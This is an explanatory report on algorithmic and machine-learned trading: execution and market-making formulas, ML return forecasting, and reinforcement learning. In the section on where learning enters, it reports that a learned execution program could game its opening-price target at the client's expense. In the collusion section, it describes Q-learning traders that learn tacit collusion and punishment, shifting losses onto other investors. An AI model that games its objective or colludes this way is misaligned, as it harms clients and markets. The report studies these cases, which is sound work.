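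**Capital at risk** is how much money the positions a system controls could lose. A normal day's inventory can badly understate it. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in August 2012 because an algorithm malfunctioned. The measure should therefore use the largest position a system's controls would allow, which for the market maker might be far more than $1 million. Firms can calculate this from their own limits, but no public total separates money controlled by software from money controlled by people.

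Measuring overnight positions leaves out most of the buying and reselling of shares that inflates volume. Work by Haynes and Roberts shows that the CFTC's futures records make an estimate possible. For shares, public filings show what many large funds own, but not whether a person or a model chose it. The measure also misses programs that close all their positions by the end of each day, even though they can lose large sums during the day.

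**Position changes made without approval** come closest to the definition of trading authority. A model has authority over $50 million if it can move that amount from one company to another without anyone's approval, but not if it can only propose the move, however often the manager accepts its advice. In the version of the example where a learned model chose Fund B's purchase, the model had authority only if the trader could not have refused.

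Regulators in the EU and Britain already hold part of the necessary data, because investment firms there must report their transactions. ESMA's *Guidelines MiFID II transaction reporting* (2016), which explain reporting under the EU's main law on securities markets, describe separate fields for the investment decision and the execution, and a firm can name a person or an algorithm in either. If Fund B's manager chose the shares and its trader bought them, the report would name people in both fields. If a learned model chose them, the report would name an algorithm for the decision and a person for the execution, though the purchase would look the same in volume statistics.

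These fields don't fully show how trading decisions were made. A broker that carries out a client's order didn't make the investment decision, so its report can't show how the client made it. The execution field names only whoever had primary responsibility, even when people and algorithms both made choices. An algorithm named in the decision field may still have needed human approval. Regulators ask firms about autonomy more directly in surveys, but they rely on the firms' own descriptions.

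In *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), the FCA says it uses the reports every day to look for market abuse, monitor markets and supervise firms. The commonly quoted shares of algorithmic trading don't come from them. Britain's reports will also cover less from 3 April 2028, when new rules remove currency derivatives.

**The ability to alter limits** matters because the other three measures depend on it. A program with a $1 million ceiling has authority over $1 million if only the risk staff can raise the ceiling. If the program can raise it to $100 million by itself, $100 million is the more accurate figure, even if the program has never used more than $1 million.

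Firms hold some evidence on this. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's guide to ESMA's 2026 guidance, firms must approve, timestamp and record every material change to an algorithm, including any that may alter its risk profile. An inspector could use these records to check who changed a limit and who agreed to it. The records are harder to compile for a whole market, partly because some firms may not know which algorithms they use. CMS reports that ESMA is concerned about firms that don't realise their outside providers' systems contain algorithms.

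## Rule-based execution and market making

Execution algorithms and market-making programs produce much of the volume counted as algorithmic. Both can run on short formulas written entirely by people, the best known of which date from 1999 and 2008. When machine learning is used, it often supplies an input to these formulas, such as a forecast of the afternoon's trading volume.

### Splitting an order

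The pension fund wants to buy a million shares over five days, or 200,000 a day if it buys evenly. Three common algorithms would each spread a day's 200,000 shares differently.

A time-weighted average price (TWAP) algorithm trades equal amounts in equal intervals. In an example from the BIS, the algorithm sells $60 million for yen over 60 minutes, at $1 million a minute. Current versions vary the timing at random so that other traders can't easily spot the pattern. They may also run slightly ahead of or behind schedule to get a better price.

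A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm buys the most shares at the times of day when trading is usually heaviest. Its benchmark is the average price of all the day's trades, weighted by their size. A fund that spreads its purchases over the day in proportion to market volume pays roughly that average.

A percentage-of-volume algorithm ignores history and buys a fixed share of whatever the market is trading at the moment.

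The table uses invented numbers and divides the day into five equal periods. About 5 million shares usually trade in a day, but only 4 million trade on this day.

| Period | Usual market volume | Volume today | TWAP buys | VWAP buys | 4%-of-volume buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500,000 | 1,200,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 48,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | 600,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
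| 4 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 1,500,000 | 700,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 28,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 |

The TWAP algorithm buys about 3% of the market's volume in the first period and 8% in the third, when few others are trading. The VWAP algorithm does well until the last period, when trading doesn't pick up as usual and its 60,000 shares make up almost 9% of the volume. The percentage-of-volume algorithm never exceeds 4%, but it ends the day 40,000 shares short.

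No algorithm can at once minimise its effect on the price, minimise the time it is exposed to other price movements and guarantee that it will finish. BIS calls this the execution trilemma. At one extreme, a pegged algorithm waits at or near the best bid and hardly disturbs the price, but the price may drift away before it has bought much. At the other, a sweeping algorithm immediately takes every offer up to a price limit on all venues it can reach, which may push the price up to that limit.

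The simple types remain popular. In The TRADE's *Algorithmic Trading Survey* (2026), 82% of traditional fund managers used VWAP algorithms, 70% used percentage-of-volume and 43% used TWAP. About 58% traded more than half their value by algorithm. More than three-quarters of the managers surveyed were in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, and all were rating algorithm providers, so the survey doesn't represent fund managers in general. *Beyond the Data* (Cocksedge, 2026) reports that hedge funds gave similar answers a year earlier, with 74% using VWAP and about 63% trading more than half their value by algorithm.

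All these programs make only part of decision 4 (when, where and at what price to trade), so an ordinary error results in a poor average price or an unfinished order. If a panic doubles the market's volume, an algorithm set to trade 4% of that volume will trade twice as fast, even if the price has become absurd. The client usually bears such losses, but BIS found that providers of currency algorithms often cover losses caused by a fault in the algorithm or by missing controls. It doubted that contracts state this clearly.

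### Weighing cost against risk

Buying 200,000 shares a day was an arbitrary choice. If the fund buys faster, it pushes the price up more, and if it buys more slowly, the price has more time to rise for unrelated reasons. An implementation shortfall algorithm sets its pace by balancing these two risks. Implementation shortfall is the difference between what the order actually cost and what it would have cost at the price when trading began. If the share price was $50.00 at the start and the fund paid $50.30 on average, the shortfall is $300,000. According to Coalition Greenwich (2021), a research firm, these algorithms handled 20% of the volume that US share-trading algorithms executed in 2020.

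Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, put the trade-off into a formula. The best schedule is the one that minimises

E(x) + λV(x)

Here x is the schedule, a list of how many shares the fund still has to buy at the end of each day. E(x) is the expected shortfall in dollars. V(x) is the variance of the shortfall, in squared dollars, and measures how far the actual shortfall may differ from the expected one. The weight λ (lambda) is the fund's risk aversion. If λ is zero, the fund minimizes only the expected shortfall.

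Their test case happens to match the pension fund's order, except that it is a sale: a million shares at $50 over five days, in a company whose shares trade 5 million a day. The mathematics is the same for a purchase. They assume that the price concession grows in proportion to the speed of trading, so buying twice as much in a day means paying twice the concession on twice as many shares. With their numbers, the two parts are:

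E(x) = $187,500 + c(n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + n₄² + n₅²)

V(x) = σ²(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + x₅²)

The fund buys n₁ shares on the first day, n₂ on the second and so on, leaving x₁, x₂ and so on still to buy at the end of each day. The constant c is $0.000002375 per squared share. The volatility σ (sigma), a typical daily price movement, is $0.95. The $187,500 covers half the gap between buying and selling prices and the lasting price rise the purchase causes, and no schedule can avoid it. Equal daily purchases minimize E, and buying everything on the first day makes V zero.

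The solution in between is

xⱼ = X · sinh(κ(T − tⱼ)) / sinh(κT)

where xⱼ is the number of shares left after day j, X is the full million, T is the five days allowed, tⱼ is the time at the end of day j, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, a standard function built from exponentials. The rate κ (kappa) determines how quickly the fund gets through its order. It is roughly √(λσ²/η), where η (eta) is the temporary price rise for each share bought in a day, here $0.0000025. Higher risk aversion or volatility speeds the fund up, and higher trading costs slow it down.

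Applied to the fund, the formulas give these schedules, in rounded numbers:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.000001 | λ = 0.000002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 200,000 | 458,000 | 571,000 |
| Day 2 | 200,000 | 252,000 | 246,000 |
| Day 3 | 200,000 | 142,000 | 107,000 |
| Day 4 | 200,000 | 86,000 | 49,000 |
| Day 5 | 200,000 | 62,000 | 28,000 |
| Expected shortfall | $0.66 million | $0.91 million | $1.14 million |
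| Standard deviation of the shortfall | $1.04 million | $0.60 million | $0.45 million |

When λ rises from zero to 0.000001, the fund buys more than twice as much on the first day. Its expected cost rises by about $250,000, but the standard deviation of that cost falls by about $440,000. If the fund bought everything on the first day, its expected cost would be $2.56 million.

The dollar amounts are out of date because Almgren and Chriss assumed a gap of 12.5 cents between buying and selling prices, but the gap for a heavily traded share can now be one cent. Proportional impact is also a simplification. Almgren and Chriss had doubts about it, and later measurements suggest that impact grows more like the square root of an order's size.

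The model also helps explain why fixed rules work so well for execution. If past price movements contain no information about the next one, the fund can calculate the whole schedule before it starts, and recalculating on the third day would give the same purchases for the remaining days. Almgren and Chriss also estimated how much a trader could gain by exploiting patterns in prices. With trading costs like those in the example, even a correlation of 0.5 between one ten-minute price movement and the next would save only about $257 a day, and the saving doesn't grow with the size of the order. Modern models may find better signals, but a signal has to be strong to save much relative to a cost of $0.91 million.

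The software again makes only decision 4, and a person usually sets the urgency, which serves as λ. The most likely error is a bad estimate of impact. If c were twice the value used in the model, the middle schedule would cost about $1.63 million instead of $0.91 million.

### Smart order routing

When an algorithm generates an order to buy 1,000 shares immediately, a smart order router selects where to send it. One exchange may offer 400 shares at $50.00, another 600 at $50.00 and a third 1,000 at $50.01. A simple router finds the best price and sends an order for 400 shares to the first exchange and one for 600 to the second.

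Displayed offers can mislead a simple order router. A market maker that wants to sell 400 shares may offer them on two exchanges and withdraw one offer as soon as the other trades, which BIS calls a liquidity mirage. More elaborate routers therefore track each venue's fill ratio, the fraction of the amount sent there that traded, and check how many orders are already waiting in the queue. Many first try to match an order privately with one from another client, because brokers assume that a hidden trade moves the price less. Brokers check that assumption against the costs of past trades.

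Routing is a small part of decision 4. A router that ranks venues badly usually costs the client a fraction of a cent per share or reveals that a large buyer is trading. A router that fails to count its completed purchases is far more dangerous, because it keeps buying after the order is filled. The broker then owns a position that no manager chose, so an error in decision 4 has overridden decision 3, the size of the position. Order limits are meant to prevent this.

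### How a market maker sets its quotes

A market maker quotes prices to buy and sell rather than executing a parent order. It sets them a little below and a little above a reference price, often the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Banks do this, as do specialist firms such as XTX, Citadel Securities and Optiver. *Algos Are 'Dominating' Buy-Side Currency Trading, Report Says* (Johnson, 2026) reports that about a quarter of investors' currency desks use such specialist firms or plan to.

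If buyers and sellers arrived in perfect alternation, the firm could leave its quotes centred on the midpoint. In practice it may buy from several sellers in a row and then hold shares that could lose value. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, derived a rule for shedding such an inventory. The firm first calculates a reservation price, the value it puts on a share given what it already holds:

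r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

In this formula, r is the reservation price, s is the midpoint and q is the number of shares the firm holds, which is negative if it has sold shares it must buy back. γ (gamma) is the firm's risk aversion, and σ is again the volatility. T is the end of the trading session and t is the present time, so T − t is the time left.

The firm then centres its quotes on r instead of s. The best gap between them is

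γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm and k measures how quickly the chance of a trade falls as a quote moves away from the midpoint. Avellaneda and Stoikov used a midpoint of $100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and a session of length 1. Those values give the following quotes:

| Shares held (q) | Time left | Reservation price | Buys at | Sells at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100.00 | $99.15 | $100.85 |
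| 2 | 1 | $99.20 | $98.35 | $100.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | $99.60 | $98.85 | $100.35 |
| −2 | 1 | $100.80 | $99.95 | $101.65 |

When the firm holds two shares, it offers to sell at $100.05 instead of $100.85, which attracts buyers, and its bid of $98.35 is too low to attract many sellers. Halfway through the session, the adjustment is half as large because the price has less time to move against the firm.

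In 1,000 simulated sessions, Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this rule with quotes of the same average width that stayed centred on the midpoint. Shifting the quotes lowered the average profit from 68.4 to 65.0 but cut the standard deviation from 12.7 to 6.6. With γ = 1, which represents a very cautious firm, the average profit was 31.4, compared with 44.0 for the centred quotes.

The simulated price moved at random, and nobody in the simulation knew where it would go next. The simulation therefore left out one of a market maker's main risks, selling to someone who has far more to buy or who knows something the market maker doesn't. Commercial systems need additional rules to handle that risk. The formula is available to anyone. The open-source trading program Hummingbot lets users set γ by hand or have the software calculate it, according to its *Guide to the Avellaneda Stoikov Strategy*.

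A market-making program controls more than an execution algorithm does. It makes decision 4 and also decision 3, choosing from minute to minute how large a position to hold. People still choose which shares it quotes, how much capital it gets and what limits apply. Its errors cost the firm's own money. If its reference price is stale and 50 cents too high, faster traders will sell to it until it detects the error or reaches a limit. Buying 20,000 shares this way loses the firm $10,000.

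### Where learning enters

A learned model can improve the inputs to these formulas without changing the formulas. The VWAP algorithm in the first table went wrong because its forecast overestimated trading at the end of the day, and a better one would have moved some of its purchases earlier. CFA Institute's *AI Pioneers in Investment Management* includes a case study from the bank State Street on predicting share volumes with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. With a bad forecast, the algorithm buys at worse times but still buys the amount the client ordered.

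Short-term price prediction is more valuable to market makers, and the Dutch market regulator has found that machine learning is common in trading firms' algorithms. Capponi, Figueroa-López and Yu (2021) derived a quoting rule that uses price forecasts. A forecast that the price will rise by ten cents has roughly the same effect as a higher s, moving both quotes up. If the forecast is wrong, the firm pays too much for shares and holds them as the price falls.

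Routing was one of the first parts of currency execution where developers used machine learning, according to BIS. A learned model can use current conditions instead of a long-run average to estimate how likely an order is to trade at each venue. Models can also recommend which algorithm to use. CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Applications in Investments* (2023) describes a system that lets the trader override the model's recommendation and records the override.

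Reinforcement learning replaces part of the formula. A program tries actions, such as waiting or buying at once, receives a score for the result and gradually learns to choose the actions that score well. The published evidence comes mostly from simulated markets. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a program that chose the size and price of its orders in three simulated markets, one with random traders and two with traders who reacted to imbalances between buying and selling. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) also used a simulator. *RL-Exec* (2025) reports beating TWAP and a version of VWAP on recorded bitcoin prices, but the recordings are from early 2020, and the traders in a recording can't react to new orders. Researchers have to assume how those traders would have reacted, and such reactions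 cause much of the cost of a large order.

A learned program may also find a way to score well that harms the client. Global Trading's *Artificial Intelligence And Equity Execution* warns that a program told to match the opening price could trade too aggressively at the opening. It might buy so much that it raised the opening price, and the client would then overpay even though the program had matched its target perfectly.

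Practitioners who sell these tools are more enthusiastic than the evidence warrants. In Alpha Events' *ML in Motion*, an interview published to promote a 2026 conference, Kathryn Zhao, head of electronic trading at the brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald, calls reinforcement learning exceptionally effective in volatile markets but gives no figures. Her account of its limits is more credible, since it doesn't help her sell anything. She says firms typically keep such programs within fixed limits, and people still set the goals and parameters, handle very large orders and step in when markets behave in ways the training data didn't cover. She also says it is a mistake to expect machine learning to predict which way prices will move. In execution, it is most useful for estimating where and when someone will be willing to trade.

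It is unclear from surveys how common machine-learned components are. In 2020, BIS found that developers of currency algorithms mostly used machine learning beforehand, to tune settings, and seldom let a program change its own logic while trading. It saw no proof yet that learned algorithms did substantially better than traditional ones. Markets Media's *AI is Growing on Buy-Side Equity Trading Desks* (2025) reported that 15% of North American investors' desks had built AI into their execution and another 25% planned to within a year. But these figures come from Coalition Greenwich interviews with only 40 traders in the summer of 2024, so 15% is six people. The survey also excluded tools supplied by brokers and vendors, which many investors rely on for execution, so more desks may have been using learned models they hadn't built.

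In The TRADE's survey, the share of fund managers using TWAP, the most mechanical type of algorithm, rose from 38% to 43% in a year, and the share using VWAP rose by one percentage point. These figures don't show the decisive shift from static rules to adaptive models that The TRADE describes in 2026. Some of the VWAP algorithms may contain a learned volume forecast, but the survey didn't cover that.

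Many traders lack the data to judge for themselves. Cocksedge quotes a currency trader at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, who said in February 2026 that his firm might send only a handful of trades a week through algorithms, too few to draw significant conclusions. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders at investment firms say that LLM agents are still far from taking over a trader's whole job, because agents might go rogue and because personal relationships matter in trading. These traders have an interest in saying so, just as brokers have an interest in promoting their algorithms.

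## How learned models choose trades

In execution, a learned model mostly supplies a forecast to a formula that carries out someone else's order. A fund manager can also use a learned model to decide what to buy or sell (decision 2) and how much to hold (decision 3). Usually, the model forecasts each share's return, and then an optimiser, a program that searches for the best portfolio under given rules, turns the forecasts into positions.

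### From data to forecast

The manager whose model ranks 3,000 companies first chooses the universe, the list of shares the model may consider. She might leave out companies so small that she couldn't sell their shares quickly. She then collects the inputs for every company and every month of the past twenty years, which might include recent price changes, trading volume and the ratio of the company's accounting value to its market value.

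The researcher also chooses the model's target, which is usually the return over the next day, week or month. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026) explains why researchers prefer returns to prices. A share price can drift from $5 to $500 over the years, while the average and spread of its returns change much less. Returns can also be compared between companies. The target also affects how much the fund trades, since a forecast for tomorrow goes out of date sooner than one for next year.

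The manager might train the model on the first twelve years of data, use the next four to choose settings such as the size of the network, and keep the last four for a test. The years have to stay in order because a model trained on data from 2020 and tested on 2015 could use information that no trader had in 2015.

### From forecast to position

The basic rule for turning forecasts into positions is called mean-variance optimisation:

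w = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ

Here w is the list of positions, as fractions of the fund's capital, and μ (mu) is the list of forecast returns above the interest on cash. Σ (capital sigma) is the covariance matrix, which records how much each share's return varies and how closely the shares move together. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. γ is again risk aversion, so a more cautious fund takes smaller positions.

Suppose γ is 2 and a fund with $100 million can trade only the shares of two similar companies, A and B. Each share has a volatility of 20% a year, and the correlation between their returns is 0.9.

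| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Position in A | Position in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | $32.9 million | $32.9 million |
| 6% | 5% | $98.7 million | −$26.3 million |

When the forecast for A rises by one percentage point, the position in A triples. The fund also sells all its B shares and goes short, selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. Because the two shares move almost together, a short position in B cancels much of the risk of owning A, so the formula has the fund bet heavily on the small difference between them. With a correlation of zero, the same change would raise the position in A only from $62.5 million to $75 million and leave the position in B unchanged.

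The fund would have to trade about $125 million of shares because of that one point. Yet even with 25 years of past returns, the estimated difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Managers therefore add limits, which account for much of the final portfolio. If the manager caps each position at half the fund and forbids short sales, the optimiser turns the new forecasts into a portfolio of $50 million of A and $17.5 million of B.

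Some newer systems merge the two stages. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) trained a model to choose portfolio weights directly, with trading costs included in its objective. They argue that forecasting models that ignore these costs rely too much on short-lived patterns in the shares of small companies, which are expensive to trade.

### Why returns are hard to predict

If traders knew that a share would rise by 5% tomorrow, they would buy it today until most of the rise had already happened. The remaining price changes come mostly from news that nobody could forecast, so the useful signal is weak. There is also less data than there appears to be. Sixty years of monthly returns on 3,000 shares make about two million rows but cover only 720 months, and when the whole market crashes, all 3,000 rows for that month largely record the same event.

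Market data is so noisy that a flexible model can easily overfit, meaning it fits accidents of the past that won't recur. If a researcher tests 1,000 worthless trading rules at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will pass by luck. If the researcher publishes only those 50, they will look like real discoveries.

Markets also change, partly because traders act on what they learn. Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, examined 204 published patterns in share returns. In the data the original researchers used, the patterns earned an average of 68 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month. Trading costs reduced this to 44, and after publication only 9 remained. Some of the original profits may have been luck, and traders who read the research may have competed away some of the rest.

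### The 2020 benchmark

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018), which appeared in a journal in 2020, is still the standard comparison of forecasting methods for shares. It used data on nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016. Its more than 900 inputs included 94 characteristics of each company, combinations of these with eight measures of the wider economy and market, and 74 industry labels.

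The measure of accuracy was out-of-sample R², the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts account for in data the model hasn't seen. A model that always predicts a return of zero scores 0%, and a less accurate one has a negative score.

| Method | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression with three inputs | 0.16% |
| Ordinary regression with all 900 or more inputs | Far below zero |
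| The same regression with a penalty on large weights (elastic net) | 0.11% |
| Regression on a few combinations of the inputs | 0.26–0.27% |
| Decision trees and neural networks | 0.33–0.40% |

The second row is a clear case of overfitting. The extra inputs contained useful information, as the later rows show, but ordinary regression also fitted so much noise that its forecasts were worse than making no forecast at all.

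Even the best methods left more than 99.5% of the variation unexplained. Such weak forecasts can still be valuable because a fund can use thousands of them at once. Someone who wins 51% of $1 bets at even odds expects to gain $2 from 100 independent bets, with a standard deviation of about $10. From 10,000 such bets, the expected gain is $200 and the standard deviation is only about $100. Bets on different shares aren't independent, so the real benefit is smaller.

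Gu and colleagues tested the value of the forecasts by buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and shorting the tenth with the lowest. They reported the annual Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by its standard deviation. Before trading costs, the neural networks' ratio was 1.35 when larger companies got more weight and 2.45 when all companies got the same weight, compared with 0.61 and 0.83 for the three-input regression. The higher ratio with equal weights suggests that much of the profit came from small companies, whose shares are the hardest to trade in quantity.

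### Larger models, before and after costs

Researchers disagree about how large such models should be. Gu and colleagues found that networks with three hidden layers did best, and suspected that share returns offer too little data and too weak a signal for deeper ones. *APT or "AIPT"?* (Didisheim, Ke and colleagues, 2024) found that models with far more factors than training observations described unseen returns much better than simple models did.

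In *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models*, Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Earlier models mostly set a company's weight in the portfolio from that company's own data, while the transformer also uses data about similar companies. On American shares from 1968 to 2022, it reached a Sharpe ratio of 4.57, compared with 4.31 for a similar network that couldn't share information between companies. Performance improved with model size up to the largest they tried, which had about a million parameters.

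A large fund could not have earned a ratio as high as 4.57. That figure is before trading costs, and Kelly and colleagues say that much of it probably depends on shares that are hard to trade. When they trained the model only on the largest companies, the ratio was 1.84. The transformer's advantage was greatest in this group, where the other machine-learning models had ratios of 1.05 to 1.18. For all companies, the transformer's ratio was 3.37 after 2002, compared with 4.57 for the whole period.

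Costs can wipe out even higher ratios. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested large models pre-trained on sequences of data from many fields. On American shares traded daily, one of them, Chronos, reached a ratio of at most 2.92 without further training. CatBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, reached 5.70 to 6.72, though it predicted the direction of returns correctly only about 51% of the time. Training the large models from scratch on financial data improved their results a great deal, and the best reached 7.62.

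Rahimikia and colleagues also deducted trading costs in the November 2026 version of their study. Some models stayed profitable at 20 basis points, but every model in their cost tables lost money at 40. A fund that trades an amount equal to its whole capital every day at 20 basis points pays about 50% of its capital a year in costs, so a forecast that changes daily has to be very good to be worth following.

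In two other recent tests, performance depended heavily on what a model traded and how often. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) describes a model that compares pictures of price charts. After costs of 10 to 20 basis points, its weekly strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 4.12 when all companies got equal weight, but 0.01 when larger companies got more weight, up to a cap. In *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026), two models had similar Sharpe ratios before costs, 0.55 for a transformer and 0.50 for an older type of network. The older network traded about eight times as much, and at a cost of 10 basis points its ratio fell to −0.38, while the transformer's stayed near 0.50.

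Some of the evidence is positive. Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov found that strategies based on deep learning still had significant returns after costs, and that common risk factors couldn't explain those returns. But a historical test can only estimate what a fund would have paid to trade, and the estimate gets less reliable as the fund grows and its trades move prices more.

### Refitting, live learning and overrides

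Because markets change, a model fitted once gradually goes out of date. The manager can have her team refit it on a schedule, say every January. They train a new version on the latest data, test it and compare its positions with those of the old one, and she decides whether to use it. The weights then stay fixed until the next January, so although the model may choose trades all year without anyone's approval, it follows a rule that people have tested.

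A model that learns in live trading changes its weights as results arrive, so people can approve only the learning procedure, the data it uses and the limits on its orders. They cannot reject a changed rule before it trades, as they can when a model is updated outside live trading. Both kinds are adaptive models, and a fund could accurately describe either as "constantly learning".

Updating a model more often does not always improve its returns. *Evolve on the Host, Predict on the Edge* (2026) compares several systems on share data from 2022 to 2024. The best was an ensemble of networks that a program kept evolving as data arrived, and it stayed profitable until trading costs reached at least ten times their realistic level. Among the conventional networks, however, only one had a statistically significant return after adjustment for common risk factors, and it was retrained monthly, while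 others updated continuously.

People can also override individual trades. If a company announces a merger that the model's data don't yet include, the manager can remove its stock from the buy list. The model only proposes trades if she reviews every order and can block it before it goes out, but it chooses nearly all of them if she steps in once a year. Even then, people choose the model's data, its objective, the securities it can trade and when to refit it.

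### Reinforcement learning and the collusion experiment

With reinforcement learning, a program can learn what to do without first forecasting returns. A simple version, Q-learning, keeps a table of scores, one for each action in each situation. After every trade, the program updates one score:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α[π + ρ max Q(s′, x′)]

Here, s is the situation, x is the size of the order and π is the profit. The last term is the best score available in the next situation, s′, and ρ (rho) is the weight on future profits. α (alpha) determines how quickly new results replace old ones. At first the program often picks orders at random (exploration), but later it nearly always picks the order with the highest score (exploitation).

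Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used Q-learning to study what happens when such programs trade against each other. Dou and Goldstein are at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, and Ji is at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In their main simulation, two programs trade a new short-lived asset in each period, much like an option about to expire. Both know exactly what the asset will be worth at the end of the period. Three other parties take part:

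- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Contrarian investors ignore news, buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees only the combined orders of the programs and the noise traders, and sets a price that keeps both its inventory and its pricing errors small.

Each program chooses among 15 order sizes. It receives the asset's current value, plus the asset's price and value from the previous period. It has no information about who else is trading and can't send messages.

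The programs could earn more by holding back. Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than usual, and each unit bought raises the price by one cent. These invented numbers, combined with the formulas used by Dou and colleagues, give the following profits:

| First program buys | Second program buys | Price rise | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 67 cents | $11.11 | $11.11 |
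| 25 | 25 | 50 cents | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 37.5 | 25 | 62.5 cents | $14.06 | $9.38 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, in which neither can gain by changing only its own order. In the second row they trade like a cartel, and both earn more. But each could then earn still more at the other's expense by buying 37.5 units, as in the third row. A human cartel would need some way to deter this.

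Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each set of conditions, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. The programs consistently earned more than competitive traders would. With little noise and many contrarian investors, they got about 75% of the way from the competitive profit to the cartel profit, which raised their profits by about 10%. The contrarian investors bore almost all the losses. Prices also reflected the asset's value less accurately, and the market became less liquid.

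The programs reached these profits in two ways, depending on the market. When there was little noise and contrarian investors were numerous, they punished aggressive trading. Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade too much for a single period. It gained and the other lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and did worse than usual. A sudden price movement caused by noise traders had the same effect if it was large enough, but a tiny one had none. The programs were in effect using the price to detect aggressive trading. When the researchers prevented them from observing the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

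The programs learned this punishment without being programmed to use it. Early on, when both traded largely at random, aggressive orders earned the best scores. Once both always placed aggressive orders, profits fell, and so did the scores for those orders. Occasional exploration then showed that small orders were more profitable after a period of moderate prices. Small orders kept prices moderate, so the same situation kept recurring and reinforced the pattern. After a large price movement, aggressive orders still had the higher scores. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

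The other mechanism, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", appeared when noise was high or contrarian investors were few. A program that places a large buy order just as noise traders also buy overpays badly and gives large orders a very low score. It then avoids them, so the score is never corrected. If a large order does well by luck, the program repeats it until the score falls to a realistic level. Because only the effects of bad luck last, both programs end up trading too cautiously, which happens to benefit them both. When the researchers forced one of them to trade more, it earned more, and the other did not retaliate. A better learner might therefore discover the extra profit and stop trading so cautiously.

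### How far the result carries over

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and there was no agreement. This is mainly a dispute about the label, which doesn't change how much the other investors in the simulation lose. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its profits and by the incentive to deviate, and they acknowledge that competition law focuses on communication or shared intent.

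The programs' slow learning is a more serious problem. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second during US trading hours, that is about three and a half to 8,500 years, and a real market would change long before then. Newer methods may learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that a more advanced type of reinforcement learning could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at the same pace. In 36% of the simulations, the programs learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period deviation unprofitable. But these programs set product prices in a market with two sellers and no random demand, which is much easier to learn than a stock exchange.

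Firms could also solve the problem of speed by training their programs in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But in the experiment, the two programs learned by trading against each other for millions of periods. Rival firms would normally train theirs separately, and it is unclear whether those programs would still cooperate when trading in the same market.

The simulated traders also had far better information than real ones. Both knew the asset's exact value, whereas the best models in the 2020 benchmark explained only 0.4% of the variation in monthly returns. When forecasts are that weak and differ between firms, a program could hardly tell from a price movement whether a rival had traded too much. Collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders rose. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of earlier research, notes that some Q-learning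 results did not hold when noise was added, and that more exploration might make collusion less stable.

However, the effect isn't limited to Q-learning or to this kind of trader. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers, trained with deep reinforcement learning, settled on wider gaps between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. The collusion result is therefore plausible for a market with a few similar, fast-learning firms and clear price signals, but nobody has shown that it holds in a real market.

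*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that separately trained agents may make the same mistakes if they are trained on similar data or built on the same underlying model. If several funds' models overvalue the same share, their errors don't cancel out, and the funds may all try to sell at once.

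## Machine learning in hedge funds and trading firms

Hedge funds are private funds for large investors. They can borrow, sell short and trade almost any asset. Quantitative or systematic funds, which trade by computerised rules instead of a manager's judgement of each trade, are the most likely to choose positions with machine learning. But people may have written those rules. A fund that always buys whichever futures rose most over the past year is systematic without using machine learning. The assets of systematic funds are therefore only an upper limit on the money those funds manage with machine learning.

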